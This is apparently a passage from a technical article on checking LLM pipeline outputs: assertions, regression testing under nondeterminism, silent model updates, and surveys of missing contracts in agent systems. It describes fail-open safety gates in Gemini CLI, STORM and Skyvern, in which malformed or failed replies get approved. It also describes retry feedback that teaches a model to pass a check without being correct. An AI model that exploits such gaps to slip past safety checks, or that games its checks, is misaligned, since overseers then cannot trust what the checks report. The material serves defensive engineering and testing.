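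Failing open can still be sensible for a minor condition. If the note to the underwriting manager is ten words too long, stopping the application would do more harm than sending the long note. The insurer should fail closed on loss amounts, because a wrong amount can cause the application to bypass the manager.

The check itself can also crash, for instance if it expects a number and receives text. If the code catches the error and continues, the check fails open, meaning the output passes without being checked. Developers may do this unintentionally, and researchers have found fail-open code in real systems. Treating a crash as a rejection is a safer default.

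### Feedback can teach the model to pass the check

Retries with feedback are not independent, so they can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Suppose the extraction model reports water damage of $96,000, and the program replies that this amount does not occur in the documents. On the retry, the model may return the correct $95,000, return $59,000 from the wrong column, or leave out the loss, and all three replies would pass the check.

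Feedback changes both e and d in the formula on the next attempt. If it halves the error rate to 5% and the check still catches 80% of errors, only 1.1% of the outputs accepted on that attempt will be wrong. If the error rate stays at 10% but the check catches only 40% of the errors, 6.6% will be wrong. The pass rate rises in both cases, so the insurer cannot use it to tell them apart and would have to compare some accepted outputs with correct extractions made by hand.

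The risk is greater when the feedback describes the check in detail, as it can in `Refine`. An example in the documentation asks for the capital of Belgium and gives the top score to any one-word answer, so "Paris" would pass as well as "Brussels". If the question were about Mexico, the same check would reject "Mexico City" and accept "Guadalajara", and a hint based on the check's code would push the model towards a wrong answer.

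As a precaution, a pipeline can keep a second check out of the feedback and run it only after the retry loop ends. For extraction, this check could compare the output with a total printed in the document. Because the model gets no feedback from this check, passing it is better evidence that the output is right.

### Where assertions come from

Someone has to think of the conditions that assertions check, and a prompt's history can suggest some of them. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers often add an instruction to a prompt after they see the model make a mistake, so the prompt's history is a partial record of what has gone wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt for movie recommendations first asks for a concise note, and a later version adds a limit of 100 words, which suggests an assertion that counts words.

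SPADE compares each version of a prompt with the previous one. GPT-4 classifies the changes, describes conditions that a good output should meet, and writes Python functions to test them. Some of these functions call a model to judge, for example, whether a reply is concise. The judging model can make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

This produces too many assertions, some of them useless. For an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched for phrases such as "unrelated" in the reply. SPADE therefore selects a subset, using outputs that people have labelled good or bad. It measures two properties of a set of assertions:

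- Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one assertion rejects.
- The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that at least one assertion rejects.

These are estimates of d and f for the whole set. The false failure rate matters because it grows with each added assertion. Ten assertions that each independently reject 5% of good outputs will together reject about 40%.

A small sample of labelled outputs may not contain every kind of failure, so a useful assertion can appear to catch nothing. To avoid discarding it, SPADE considers whether one assertion subsumes another, meaning that it would reject everything the other rejects. For example, a test for a JSON list with at least two items subsumes a test for a JSON list. SPADE then solves an optimisation problem:

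minimise |F′| + |G|, subject to coverage(F′) ≥ α and false failure rate(F′) ≤ τ.

F′ is the selected set, and G contains the rejected candidates that nothing in F′ subsumes. Therefore, a candidate can be left out without penalty only if a selected assertion already catches the failures it would catch.

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each, requiring the selected assertions to catch at least 60% of bad outputs and reject at most 25% of good ones. The baseline kept every assertion that individually rejected at most 25% of good outputs. For a pipeline that suggests outfits, the baseline kept 67 assertions, which together rejected 88% of good outputs, while SPADE kept 40, which together rejected 22%.

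In Shankar and colleagues' evaluation, SPADE kept an average of 42% of the candidates across the nine pipelines, compared with 56% for the baseline. It rejected 10% of good outputs on average, compared with the baseline's 32%, but its average coverage was lower, at 93% rather than almost 100%. These figures may be optimistic for new outputs because both selection and evaluation used the same labelled examples. Each pipeline had only one prompt, so the evaluation did not cover conditions that connect several steps.

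### Criteria that change as people see outputs

SPADE can only find conditions that the developer has already put into a prompt. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that involves people more directly. A model proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate assertions for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the assertions that best match these marks.

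On a pipeline that writes product descriptions, EvalGen's four assertions caught 73% of bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also rejected 39% of good outputs. On a pipeline that extracts information from medical conversations, each tool's assertions caught only 33% of bad outputs and rejected 10% of good ones.

With EvalGen's figures, the formula for w implies that such checks would reduce the share of bad product descriptions from 49% of all outputs to 30% of accepted ones. For the medical outputs, the share would fall only from 32% to 26%. Independent retries would not lower the 30% or the 26%.

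Nine practitioners then used EvalGen on a pipeline that extracts well-known names from tweets. Several changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

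Participants also meant different things by the same words. One who wanted no hashtags would have rejected "Nike" if it came from "#Nike", while another only wanted the # symbol removed. Both received the same assertion, which checked only for the symbol and therefore suited only the second participant. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. Their study was small, and participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, but they doubt that more time would have stopped the criteria from changing.

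*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts revised their criteria after seeing outputs, often by adding points about formatting and readability. The paper raises the question of how much these revisions reflect a real change in what matters and how much they are reactions to the particular outputs the experts saw. Criteria revised in reaction to one batch of outputs may not suit the next.

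A check can therefore go out of date even when its code hasn't changed. An underwriter may at first call every loss under $1,000 immaterial, then see a file with twelve small thefts and decide that repeated losses matter. An assertion based on the earlier labels would now be wrong. The insurer needs to store the version of the criteria with each trace, as it does for prompts and policies, and relabel old examples when the criteria change.

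Drift in human ratings can also make a pipeline seem to improve. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted a model judge to people's ratings of research ideas and used it to select new ones. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But they also rated one unchanged idea both times, and its rating rose by 0.44 points. Adjusting for this drift eliminated the gain. The insurer could check for drift by including a few old, unchanged cases in every batch that its underwriters label.

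## How can a regression test work when the same input gives different outputs?

The simplest regression test saves a program's output and compares it with the output after a change. This works for the code that adds up material losses, which returns the same total every time. It fails for the referral step's note to the manager, because the model may word the note differently in every run even when nothing has changed. A test that required identical text would keep rejecting good notes, and developers would soon ignore it.

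### Why temperature zero is not enough

Many models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly the decoder picks tokens. At zero, the decoder always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. But hosted models still give different replies at zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains.

Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. A forum post about the article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. The article, as quoted by the programmer Willison, says this variation in server load is the main reason that hosted models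 are not deterministic. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the decoder picks, and the rest of the reply may differ as a result.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of a coding agent run twice on the same task at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

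Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well a system works. One model in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero. If a team tests at zero but runs the pipeline at another temperature, the test results may not reflect how well the pipeline works in use.

### What to compare instead

Developers can replace exact comparison in several ways, each with its own blind spot:

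| Method | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check properties that every good output must have | Every amount in the extracted list occurs in the documents | Wrong outputs that have the property, such as a list without the fire |
| Run the cases repeatedly and compare pass rates | The extracted list matches a clerk's list in 95% of runs before a change and 90% after it | Small falls, and falls on one kind of case that gains on others hide |
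| Replay recorded model replies through the surrounding code | The code still rejects a reply that breaks off halfway | Any change in what the model returns |

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends the first method for products such as clinical research software. A team keeps a frozen set of test cases and reruns it whenever the model, prompt, retrieval system or documents change, checking for broken constraints and ignoring differences in wording.

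When nobody knows the right answer, a test can check a property that relates two outputs, called a metamorphic relation. For example, reversing the order of the documents should not change the list of losses. Such a test cannot catch an error that the model makes both times.

Recorded replies make the test deterministic, so exact comparison works, and the test costs almost nothing to run. They also let developers test how the code handles rare replies, such as a refusal where it expects a list. But if a developer rewords the extraction prompt, a replay test will still pass, because the model never receives the new prompt.

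A team can also test a new contract on recorded traces. If the new check finds a violation in a trace, the pipeline did produce that output. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses recorded traces this way and reports saving 100% of the cost of model calls. A new version of the pipeline has no traces yet, so the team has to run it to test it, though it can reuse results from the old version.

### Comparing two pass rates

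Suppose the insurer rewords the extraction prompt. The old version produced a correct list in 323 of 340 runs (95%), and the new one does so in 306 of 340 (90%). To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a tester can calculate

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[2p̄(1 − p̄) / n],

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of runs of each version. Here Z is about 2.5. A one-sided 5% test reports a fall when Z exceeds 1.645, which would happen in about 5% of comparisons if the two versions were equally good. The test is one-sided because it looks only for a fall.

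The tester also has to choose n before starting. This depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real fall of a given size. Bhardwaj gives the standard formula:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are now the true pass rates. For a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. To detect a fall from 95% to 90%, the insurer needs

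n = 2.487² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 340

runs of each version. With only 100, the test would detect this fall less than 40% of the time. The number of runs rises steeply for smaller falls because the difference is squared:

| Fall to detect | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 110 |
| 95% to 90% | about 340 |
| 95% to 94% | about 6,400 |

The formula assumes that runs are independent. If the provider stores replies and returns the same one to a repeated prompt, 340 runs may provide far less information than 340 independent ones. Running eighty old applications a little over four times each can show whether the new prompt is worse on those eighty, but running 340 different applications once each gives better evidence about applications the insurer has not yet seen. If a model judge is the oracle, its mistakes also affect the measured pass rate.

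### Fail, pass or inconclusive

A conventional test either passes or fails. Bhardwaj's tool, AgentAssay, adds a third verdict when it compares two versions:

- **Fail:** the fall is statistically significant, and the observed difference is at least δ, a minimum that the team chooses.
- **Pass:** the fall is not significant, and the test had enough power to detect one that matters.
- **Inconclusive:** anything else.

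The power condition prevents a team from getting a pass by running the prompt too few times. Suppose the old prompt succeeds in 19 of 20 runs and the new one in 18. The difference is not significant, but a test this small would usually miss a 5-point fall, so the right verdict is inconclusive. A pass can still be wrong, because a test with 80% power misses one in five real falls of the size it was designed to detect.

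If the insurer sets δ to 5 points to catch a 5-point fall, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time when the true fall is exactly 5 points, regardless of the number of runs. The insurer should calculate n for a 5-point fall but set δ lower, perhaps at 3 points. With 340 runs, differences smaller than 3 points would rarely be significant anyway.

AgentAssay can also compare a single version with a fixed minimum pass rate. The version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its pass rate is at or above the minimum. If the minimum is 85% and 90% of runs succeed, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200.

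A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is strong enough. Suppose a team wants to detect a drop in pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. Bhardwaj's formulas imply an average of about 54 runs, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on five models, with 7,605 runs in total. In the part that compared testing methods, the pass rate stayed at 100%, so the experiment did not show whether any method would detect a real fall in the pass rate. AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of runs, which include the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with a reported power of 86%, while comparing pass rates detected none. A change in fingerprint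 is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean the output is worse, since a longer answer may be just as good.

### How much do agents' scores vary?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

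Although nothing changed between the ten runs, the gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran each version once could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, so each agent would need 4,500 or 18,000 attempts, respectively.

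An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The insurer would want to know both the average and the consistency, because an application near the $250,000 limit might go to a manager in one run and get an automatic quote in the next.

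These figures come from open-weight coding agents that choose their own actions over many turns. A pipeline with four fixed steps may vary less, so the insurer should measure how much its own pipeline varies before deciding how many runs it needs.

### Testing by slices

An overall pass rate can rise while one kind of case gets worse. Suppose 90% of applications contain typed documents and 10% contain scans. A new extraction prompt raises the pass rate on typed documents from 95% to 97% but lowers it on scans from 80% to 65%. The overall rate rises from 93.5% to 93.8%.

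To find such problems, a team can divide its test cases into groups of related cases, called slices, and compare the pass rate in each. The insurer could group applications by document type or by previous insurer. But each slice has fewer cases, and false alarms add up across slices as they do across assertions. With twenty independent slices and a 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. AgentAssay applies a stricter significance level when it tests many scenarios, so each scenario needs more runs.

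Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, address the cost with a method for choosing which slices to test first after a change. They applied it to a coding agent on the same 500 software issues:

1. CASPER takes logs from the old version and calculates ten measures of the agent's behaviour, such as the share of its turns spent on testing.
2. A search algorithm groups tasks on which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome, either success or failure. The slices contained between 5 and 19 tasks.
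3. The new version attempts one to four tasks from each slice.
4. CASPER uses the changes in outcomes and behaviour to predict which slices have got worse, and puts those at the top of the list.

Muse and colleagues tested two model changes and two prompt changes. The table shows that some slices got worse even when the overall score improved.

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
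|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

CASPER's ranking scored 7.7% to 49.5% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worse slices appear. Running more tasks from each slice generally helped. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Muse and colleagues reported the best of twelve variants for each change.

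Some of the slices may also have gotten worse by chance. Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression, even a single task. CASPER groups tasks with the same outcome, so many slices had no failures under the old version and could only stay the same or get worse. Given the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found, rerunning the old version would probably have made some slices look worse too. Before acting on a small slice, a team should rerun both versions on it several times.

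### When a better prompt makes an application worse

Developers often add general advice to a prompt, hoping to improve everything at once. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 30 cases for each of three tasks: extracting data as JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following formatting instructions.

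When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen's score on extraction rose from 4 to 22 out of 30, but its score on questions with citations fell from 26 to 9. With the same rules, Llama's score on these questions rose from 19 to 22. A team that tested only extraction, or only Llama, would have missed the fall in Qwen's score.

Commey also tried advice written to avoid conflicts with the tasks' own instructions. Qwen's score on the questions still fell from 26 to 21, and Llama's fell from 19 to 16. These smaller differences could be due to chance, since each model attempted each case only once. Newer models may also give different results. The question test checked only for citation markers and expected words, not whether the sources supported the answers.

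The first prompt change in Muse and colleagues' study, made by the coding agent's developers, mainly reworded the instructions for submitting a finished solution, yet the share of solved tasks fell by 5.8 percentage points. Part of that fall may also be noise, but it suggests that even an edit to administrative instructions is worth testing.

Some teams automate the decision with a release gate, which blocks a new version if its scores fall too far. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a trial on 60 cases sampled from each of two sets of support tickets. Removing important safety constraints from the prompt cut the share of outputs that complied with policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the gate blocked both versions. It also blocked a subtler change that lowered compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. Two points is about one case in 60, so a gate this strict could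 easily block a version that is no worse than the last.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 evaluations of an application over four weeks. The gate rejected the first two because only 50% of answers had the required evidence, below the 56% minimum, and approved the other 36. Approvals alone do not show that a gate works, because it may have missed regressions. Deliberately breaking a prompt, as in the support-ticket trial, gives better evidence of whether the gate catches them.

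### When the model changes without notice

A pipeline can also get worse when its team has changed nothing, because the provider has updated the model. Developers can reduce this risk by pinning, which means requesting a specific version instead of a name that always refers to the latest one. Pinning only works while the provider keeps that version available. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) studied five OpenAI models, four of which were no longer available by January 2024.

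A hosted model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the token probabilities of hosted models. Between June and December 2025, it detected one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service and three in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks. It also detected one in xAI's Grok 4 between July and October. These changes did not necessarily make the models worse. On another service, the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

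Some providers do not reveal token probabilities, but a team can still compare samples of text. Dima and colleagues had each OpenAI model write thousands of short texts, then measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

The method compares two samples of texts by the share of texts in each with a value of at most x. If the gap between the two shares is too large to be chance, the model has probably changed. The method could distinguish between the models in the study, but a minor update to one model is harder to detect than the difference between two models.

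*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats change detection as a hypothesis test of whether the model's parameters have changed. A good detector has to limit false alarms and missed changes while using few enough tokens that users can run it often. Parameters can change through further training or through quantization, which stores them with less precision to save memory. The test detects only whether the model has changed, so the insurer still needs a fixed set of applications to check whether extraction has got worse.

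The insurer should run this set on a schedule as well as after its own changes. Silent model updates also complicate comparisons between prompts. If the insurer tests the old prompt in March, the provider updates the model in April, and the insurer tests the new prompt in May, the difference in results combines the effects of both changes. Running the two prompts alternately on the same day avoids this.

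### Recorded inputs or new ones?

After changing the extraction step, the insurer also has to decide how to test the merging step. It can use extraction results it recorded earlier, or run the new extraction step and pass on its output. With recorded inputs, any significant fall in the pass rate must come from the merging step itself, including its model. But the new extraction step may produce results unlike any of the recorded ones.

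Suppose an applicant had two separate thefts of $70,000 each in June 2024, and $150,000 of other losses. The old extraction step gave the exact date of each theft. The new one gives both as 1 June, because the reworded prompt asks only for the month and the schema requires a full date, so the merging step now treats the thefts as one loss. The total falls from $290,000 to $220,000, and the application gets an automatic quote instead of going to a manager.

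A test of the merging step on recorded inputs would pass, because those inputs still have the exact dates. A test of the extraction step would pass too if it checked only the amounts and the date format. The insurer can catch the error by running old applications through the entire new pipeline and comparing the referral decisions with the correct ones.

Testing different combinations of the old and new extraction and merging steps can then locate the cause. If the old merging step fails with the new extraction results but works with the old ones, the change in extraction caused the problem. Commey similarly recommends testing document retrieval separately from the answers that a model writes from the documents.

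Recordings go out of date especially quickly for agents that choose their own actions. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length, and from then on the model received different inputs. A recording from the middle of one run may therefore show a situation that the new version would rarely reach.

In the theft example, the recorded inputs are still useful for testing a repair. The insurer could add a field that shows whether a date is exact or only gives the month, and tell the merging model not to treat a shared month as evidence of a duplicate. The insurer would then need to test the merging step on the old records to check that it still combines real duplicates, and on new records to check that it keeps the two thefts separate.

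## Do existing systems enforce the contracts they need?

Schemas, assertions and tests only help if developers apply them to the right conditions. To find out whether developers do this, Weng and colleagues examined call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, which are programs that let a model choose actions such as editing files or browsing the web. The 40 systems contain 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, and include the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Gemini CLI, from Google.

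### Finding checks that are missing

Reading a program's code reveals the checks it makes, but not the ones it lacks. Weng and colleagues therefore needed an account of what each call site should check that did not come from the existing checks. They divided the work among four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited what each could see:

1. A specification agent read the code and described the call site's job: what the model receives, what it must produce, how the program uses the result, and how much the result may vary. The description had to remain true even if developers replaced every existing prompt format, schema and check.
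2. A derivation agent saw only this description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them, which became the expected contract.
3. An extraction agent saw the code but not the expected contract. It listed the constraints that the program enforces, which became the implemented contract.
4. A comparison agent received the description and both contracts, and judged whether the program met each expected constraint.

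The derivation agent could include a constraint only if it could give an example of a failure that could occur without it. Constraints also could not reject acceptable outputs or repeat one another. The agent then decided whether each constraint belonged before the call, in the request, or after the reply, and which assurance level it needed.

The description of the extraction step in the insurance pipeline might say that the step lists every past loss in the documents and that a later step adds up the amounts. From this alone, an agent could work out that every amount must come from the documents. An agent that had first read code that doesn't check this might not have noticed that the check was missing.

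Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They made 17,428 judgments, covering every expected contract, every comparison, and samples from the two largest tasks. The reviewers of the expected contracts could not see the code.

The separation was imperfect because the specification agent had seen the code, so its description could have reflected existing design choices. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this. Excluding these descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

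### What programs do with the replies

Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 outputs and traced where the program used each one. They found that 48% could reach control flow or execution, meaning the program could use the output to choose what to do next or run it as code. If the materiality model chose a follow-up action such as "ask_underwriter", that choice would count, unlike the note to the manager.

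Of these 437 outputs, 40% were free text, which is harder to check than a choice from a list. And 73% went only to the program or to other models, so no user saw them before they took effect. In STORM, a system that researches and writes encyclopedia-style articles, outputs pass through chains of up to 12 model calls. If we also count outputs that reach a decision through such chains, the 48% rises to 54%.

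Developers did not better protect the call sites whose output could reach a decision. At those sites, 20.5% of the constraints existed only as requests in the prompt, compared with 22.1% elsewhere. Programs made it impossible for the model to break a constraint in 6.7% of cases, compared with 9.8% elsewhere.

### Many checks, but often the wrong ones

At 82% of call sites, the code checks something both before and after the call. But programs failed to fully meet 63% of the expected constraints. Only 26 of the 492 call sites with a judged contract (5.3%) met every constraint, and the median call site met a third of them.

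The results differ by phase:

| Phase | Implemented constraints that code checks | Expected constraints unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 86% | 62% |
| In the request | 25% | 47% |
| After the reply | 97% | 72% |

Postconditions have the highest figure in both columns. This is possible because the first column covers only the constraints that developers included, while the second covers those that the call site needs. Suppose the extraction step has two postconditions, that the reply parses and that every amount is a number, and code checks both. The step scores 100% in the first column. If it also needs to check that each amount occurs in the documents, that each page number exists and that no loss appears without a date, it lacks three of the five checks it needs and scores 60% in the second column.

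Weng and colleagues found that programs across the 40 systems often checked whether a reply had the right form, but less often whether its content was acceptable. After the call, the most common mechanisms were extracting the usable part of a reply (557 cases) and handling errors or retrying (479). Programs compared a value with a permitted list or range in only 114 cases. In total, the programs enforced or requested 5,017 constraints, nearly twice the 2,699 that the derivation agents expected, so the problem was not a general shortage of checks.

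Some missing checks would have been easy to write. Weng and colleagues found 268 constraints on a reply's form that programs stated only in the prompt, although code could have checked them. For example, TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, asks a model to choose at most eight market indicators and use their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

Other checks cover only some paths through the program. SWE-agent, a coding agent, accepts replies in several formats and is supposed to allow one action per reply, but it enforces this limit only for function calls.

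### When approval is the default

STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests either "Yes." or "No." followed by a reason, but the code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", and approves it otherwise. The last three replies in this table are made up:

| Model's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "Yes." | Approved |
| "No. The input violates reason 2." | Rejected |
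| "no" | Approved |
| "I can't help with that." | Approved |
| "Nothing is wrong with this topic." | Rejected |

Even if the model judged every topic correctly, the gate would still let some bad ones through because it lacks a postcondition requiring the reply to be one of the two permitted answers. The program could approve only the exact reply "Yes." and reject or retry everything else.

Gemini CLI has an optional safety check with a similar fault. Before a tool call, it asks a model whether the call complies with a security policy, and the model can allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or does not parse, the code returns "allow". The function can end in six ways, and five of them allow the call.

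Two later safeguards in Gemini CLI would block the call if the check reported an error, but they never do because the check returns an ordinary approval when it fails. An auditor who saw only the final "allow" in the trace could not tell whether the model had approved the call or had never answered.

Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this fail-open kind in 30 of the 40 systems. In another system, the web-browsing automation tool Skyvern, the policy check correctly denied an action, but the code that executed actions never read the decision.

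### How many of the gaps can cause harm?

The 63% of constraints that programs did not fully meet amount to 1,697 gaps. Weng and colleagues then examined by hand whether each gap could let a bad reply cause a security problem, either through an attacker's text or through the model's own mistake. They excluded 1,407 gaps, or 83%:

| Reason for exclusion | Gaps |
|---|---|
| The gap arises before there is a reply | 716 |
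| A working validator or a later check stops the bad value | 303 |
| Nothing uses the value, or it never reaches security-relevant code | 137 |
| The only effect is a failed run or lower quality | 132 |
| The gap needs unusual settings or is in unused code | 84 |
| Other reasons | 35 |

These gaps are harmless only from a security standpoint. The screening would exclude a vague instruction to the materiality model, because that gap arises before the reply. But the instruction could still cause the model to label a large loss immaterial, and the application would then get an automatic quote. An insurer that wants correct decisions would have to screen the gaps again by its own criteria.

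The other 290 gaps affected outputs that could cause harm, but many were irrelevant to how the harm would happen. For example, a missing check for empty replies makes no difference if the danger is a reply that names a forbidden action. For 114 gaps, about 7% of all gaps, enforcing the missing constraint would block or narrow the path to harm.

Because several gaps can have the same cause, Weng and colleagues grouped the 114 into 60 mechanisms and tested whether each could occur in the running software. They triggered 38, including some that needed no attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, a system in which a model picks other AI models to carry out a task, chose one that was not on the list of candidates. JARVIS did not check the choice against that list.

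The 22 mechanisms that did not trigger give only limited reassurance. In 15 cases, the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the bad value, and a different model might not refuse. In three, the model did not make the necessary mistake, and in four the researchers could not complete the test. They used a single substitute model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and tried at most ten wordings of each request. The results show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would with each system's usual model.

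Weng and colleagues then patched all 38 triggered mechanisms by adding the missing constraint in code. The patches were between 1 and 366 lines long, and each stopped the original failure. For 23 mechanisms, no other version of the failure remained. The other 15 fixes were partial, often because the missing constraint required a judgment about meaning or a secure environment that a patch could not provide. Labelling outside text as untrusted in the prompt was less reliable, helping with one of the two mechanisms where it could have made a difference.

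### Are the expected contracts too strict?

The 5.3% figure depends heavily on how many constraints each contract contains. If a call site needs four constraints and has an independent 37% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all four only 2% of the time. Even with a 90% chance for each, it would meet all four only 66% of the time. A more detailed contract therefore makes the same program look worse, so the 5.3% doesn't measure the share of call sites that work.

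The 63% also includes constraints that programs met in part. In 39% of cases, the program checked the right property but not for every value, condition or path. In another 4%, it checked too late or too weakly. Constraints that were missing altogether, or that the program's behaviour contradicted, account for only 20%.

A check elsewhere in the program can also make a constraint at the call site unnecessary. Of the 303 gaps excluded because something stopped the bad value, 138 had an independent check later in the program. Meyer, who argued that a contract should assign each condition to one party, might not have considered these gaps faults. But a developer could later remove the check without realising that the call site depends on it.

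The reviewers rarely disagreed about whether the constraints were necessary and not too strict. Their agreement was 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which can be low when almost all judgments are the same. The reviewers were two of the study's own authors, so their agreement does not show that a system's developers would accept the same constraints.

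Contracts written by models can catch real faults, but they can also raise false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested contracts that models inferred from descriptions of conventional functions. One contract exposed a square-root function that was less precise than its description required. Another raised a false alarm when a function for calculating angles received three inputs of −1, for which the function's behaviour was undefined. A precondition excluding such inputs would have prevented the alarm.

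The expected contracts are therefore more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring how many call sites are faulty. The 38 triggered failures are stronger evidence because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of what a contract should contain. They also occurred in systems where most call sites had checks, so an auditor cannot judge a pipeline by counting its checks.

### Surveys of more projects

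Simpler surveys of more projects have found related problems. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) identified 546 defects in 100 applications. In 26 of the applications, the model's output was in a format the rest of the program could not use properly.

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) ran an automated code analyser on 692 open-source projects. The analyser flagged 43.6% of them for treating a model's reply as free text in at least one place where later code needed structured data, and 55% for making at least one call without pinning the model version. People checked a sample of the warnings and found that about 13% of each kind were wrong. The analyser reads one file at a time, so it can miss a setting or check in another file.

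Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at tests and safeguards in 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. The categories in the table overlap:

| Type of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests | 49.7% |
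| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 5.1% |

Most projects therefore test their ordinary code, but only eight visibly test what happens when someone tries to manipulate the model. Some security tests are quite specific. Browser Use, a web-browsing agent, tests that it blocks prohibited sites and removes password fields from the page data it collects.

Safeguards were common but did not necessarily cover every route to an action. Of the 148 projects in which the agent could run commands on the host computer, about 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, and 70% could isolate the agent's actions from the rest of the computer. But in 152 of the 157 projects, an agent could gain similar powers by more than one route, such as a built-in tool and a plug-in, so a project might require permission on one route but not another.

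Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to what it protects instead of to one interface. The insurer, for example, could put its check in the function that sends quotes, so that the check covers applications from both the website and an overnight batch. They also recommend a test that fails if someone removes the control.

The study recorded whether safeguards and tests existed but did not check whether they worked. The reviewers could not see protections in hosted services, and they did not measure how consistently they classified the same material. The percentages therefore roughly indicate common practice, but they cannot be used to count vulnerable projects.

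### Which parts do developers test?

For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications. They classified by hand a sample of 377 functions from the frameworks and 382 from the applications.

| Part tested | Frameworks | Applications |
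|---|---|---|
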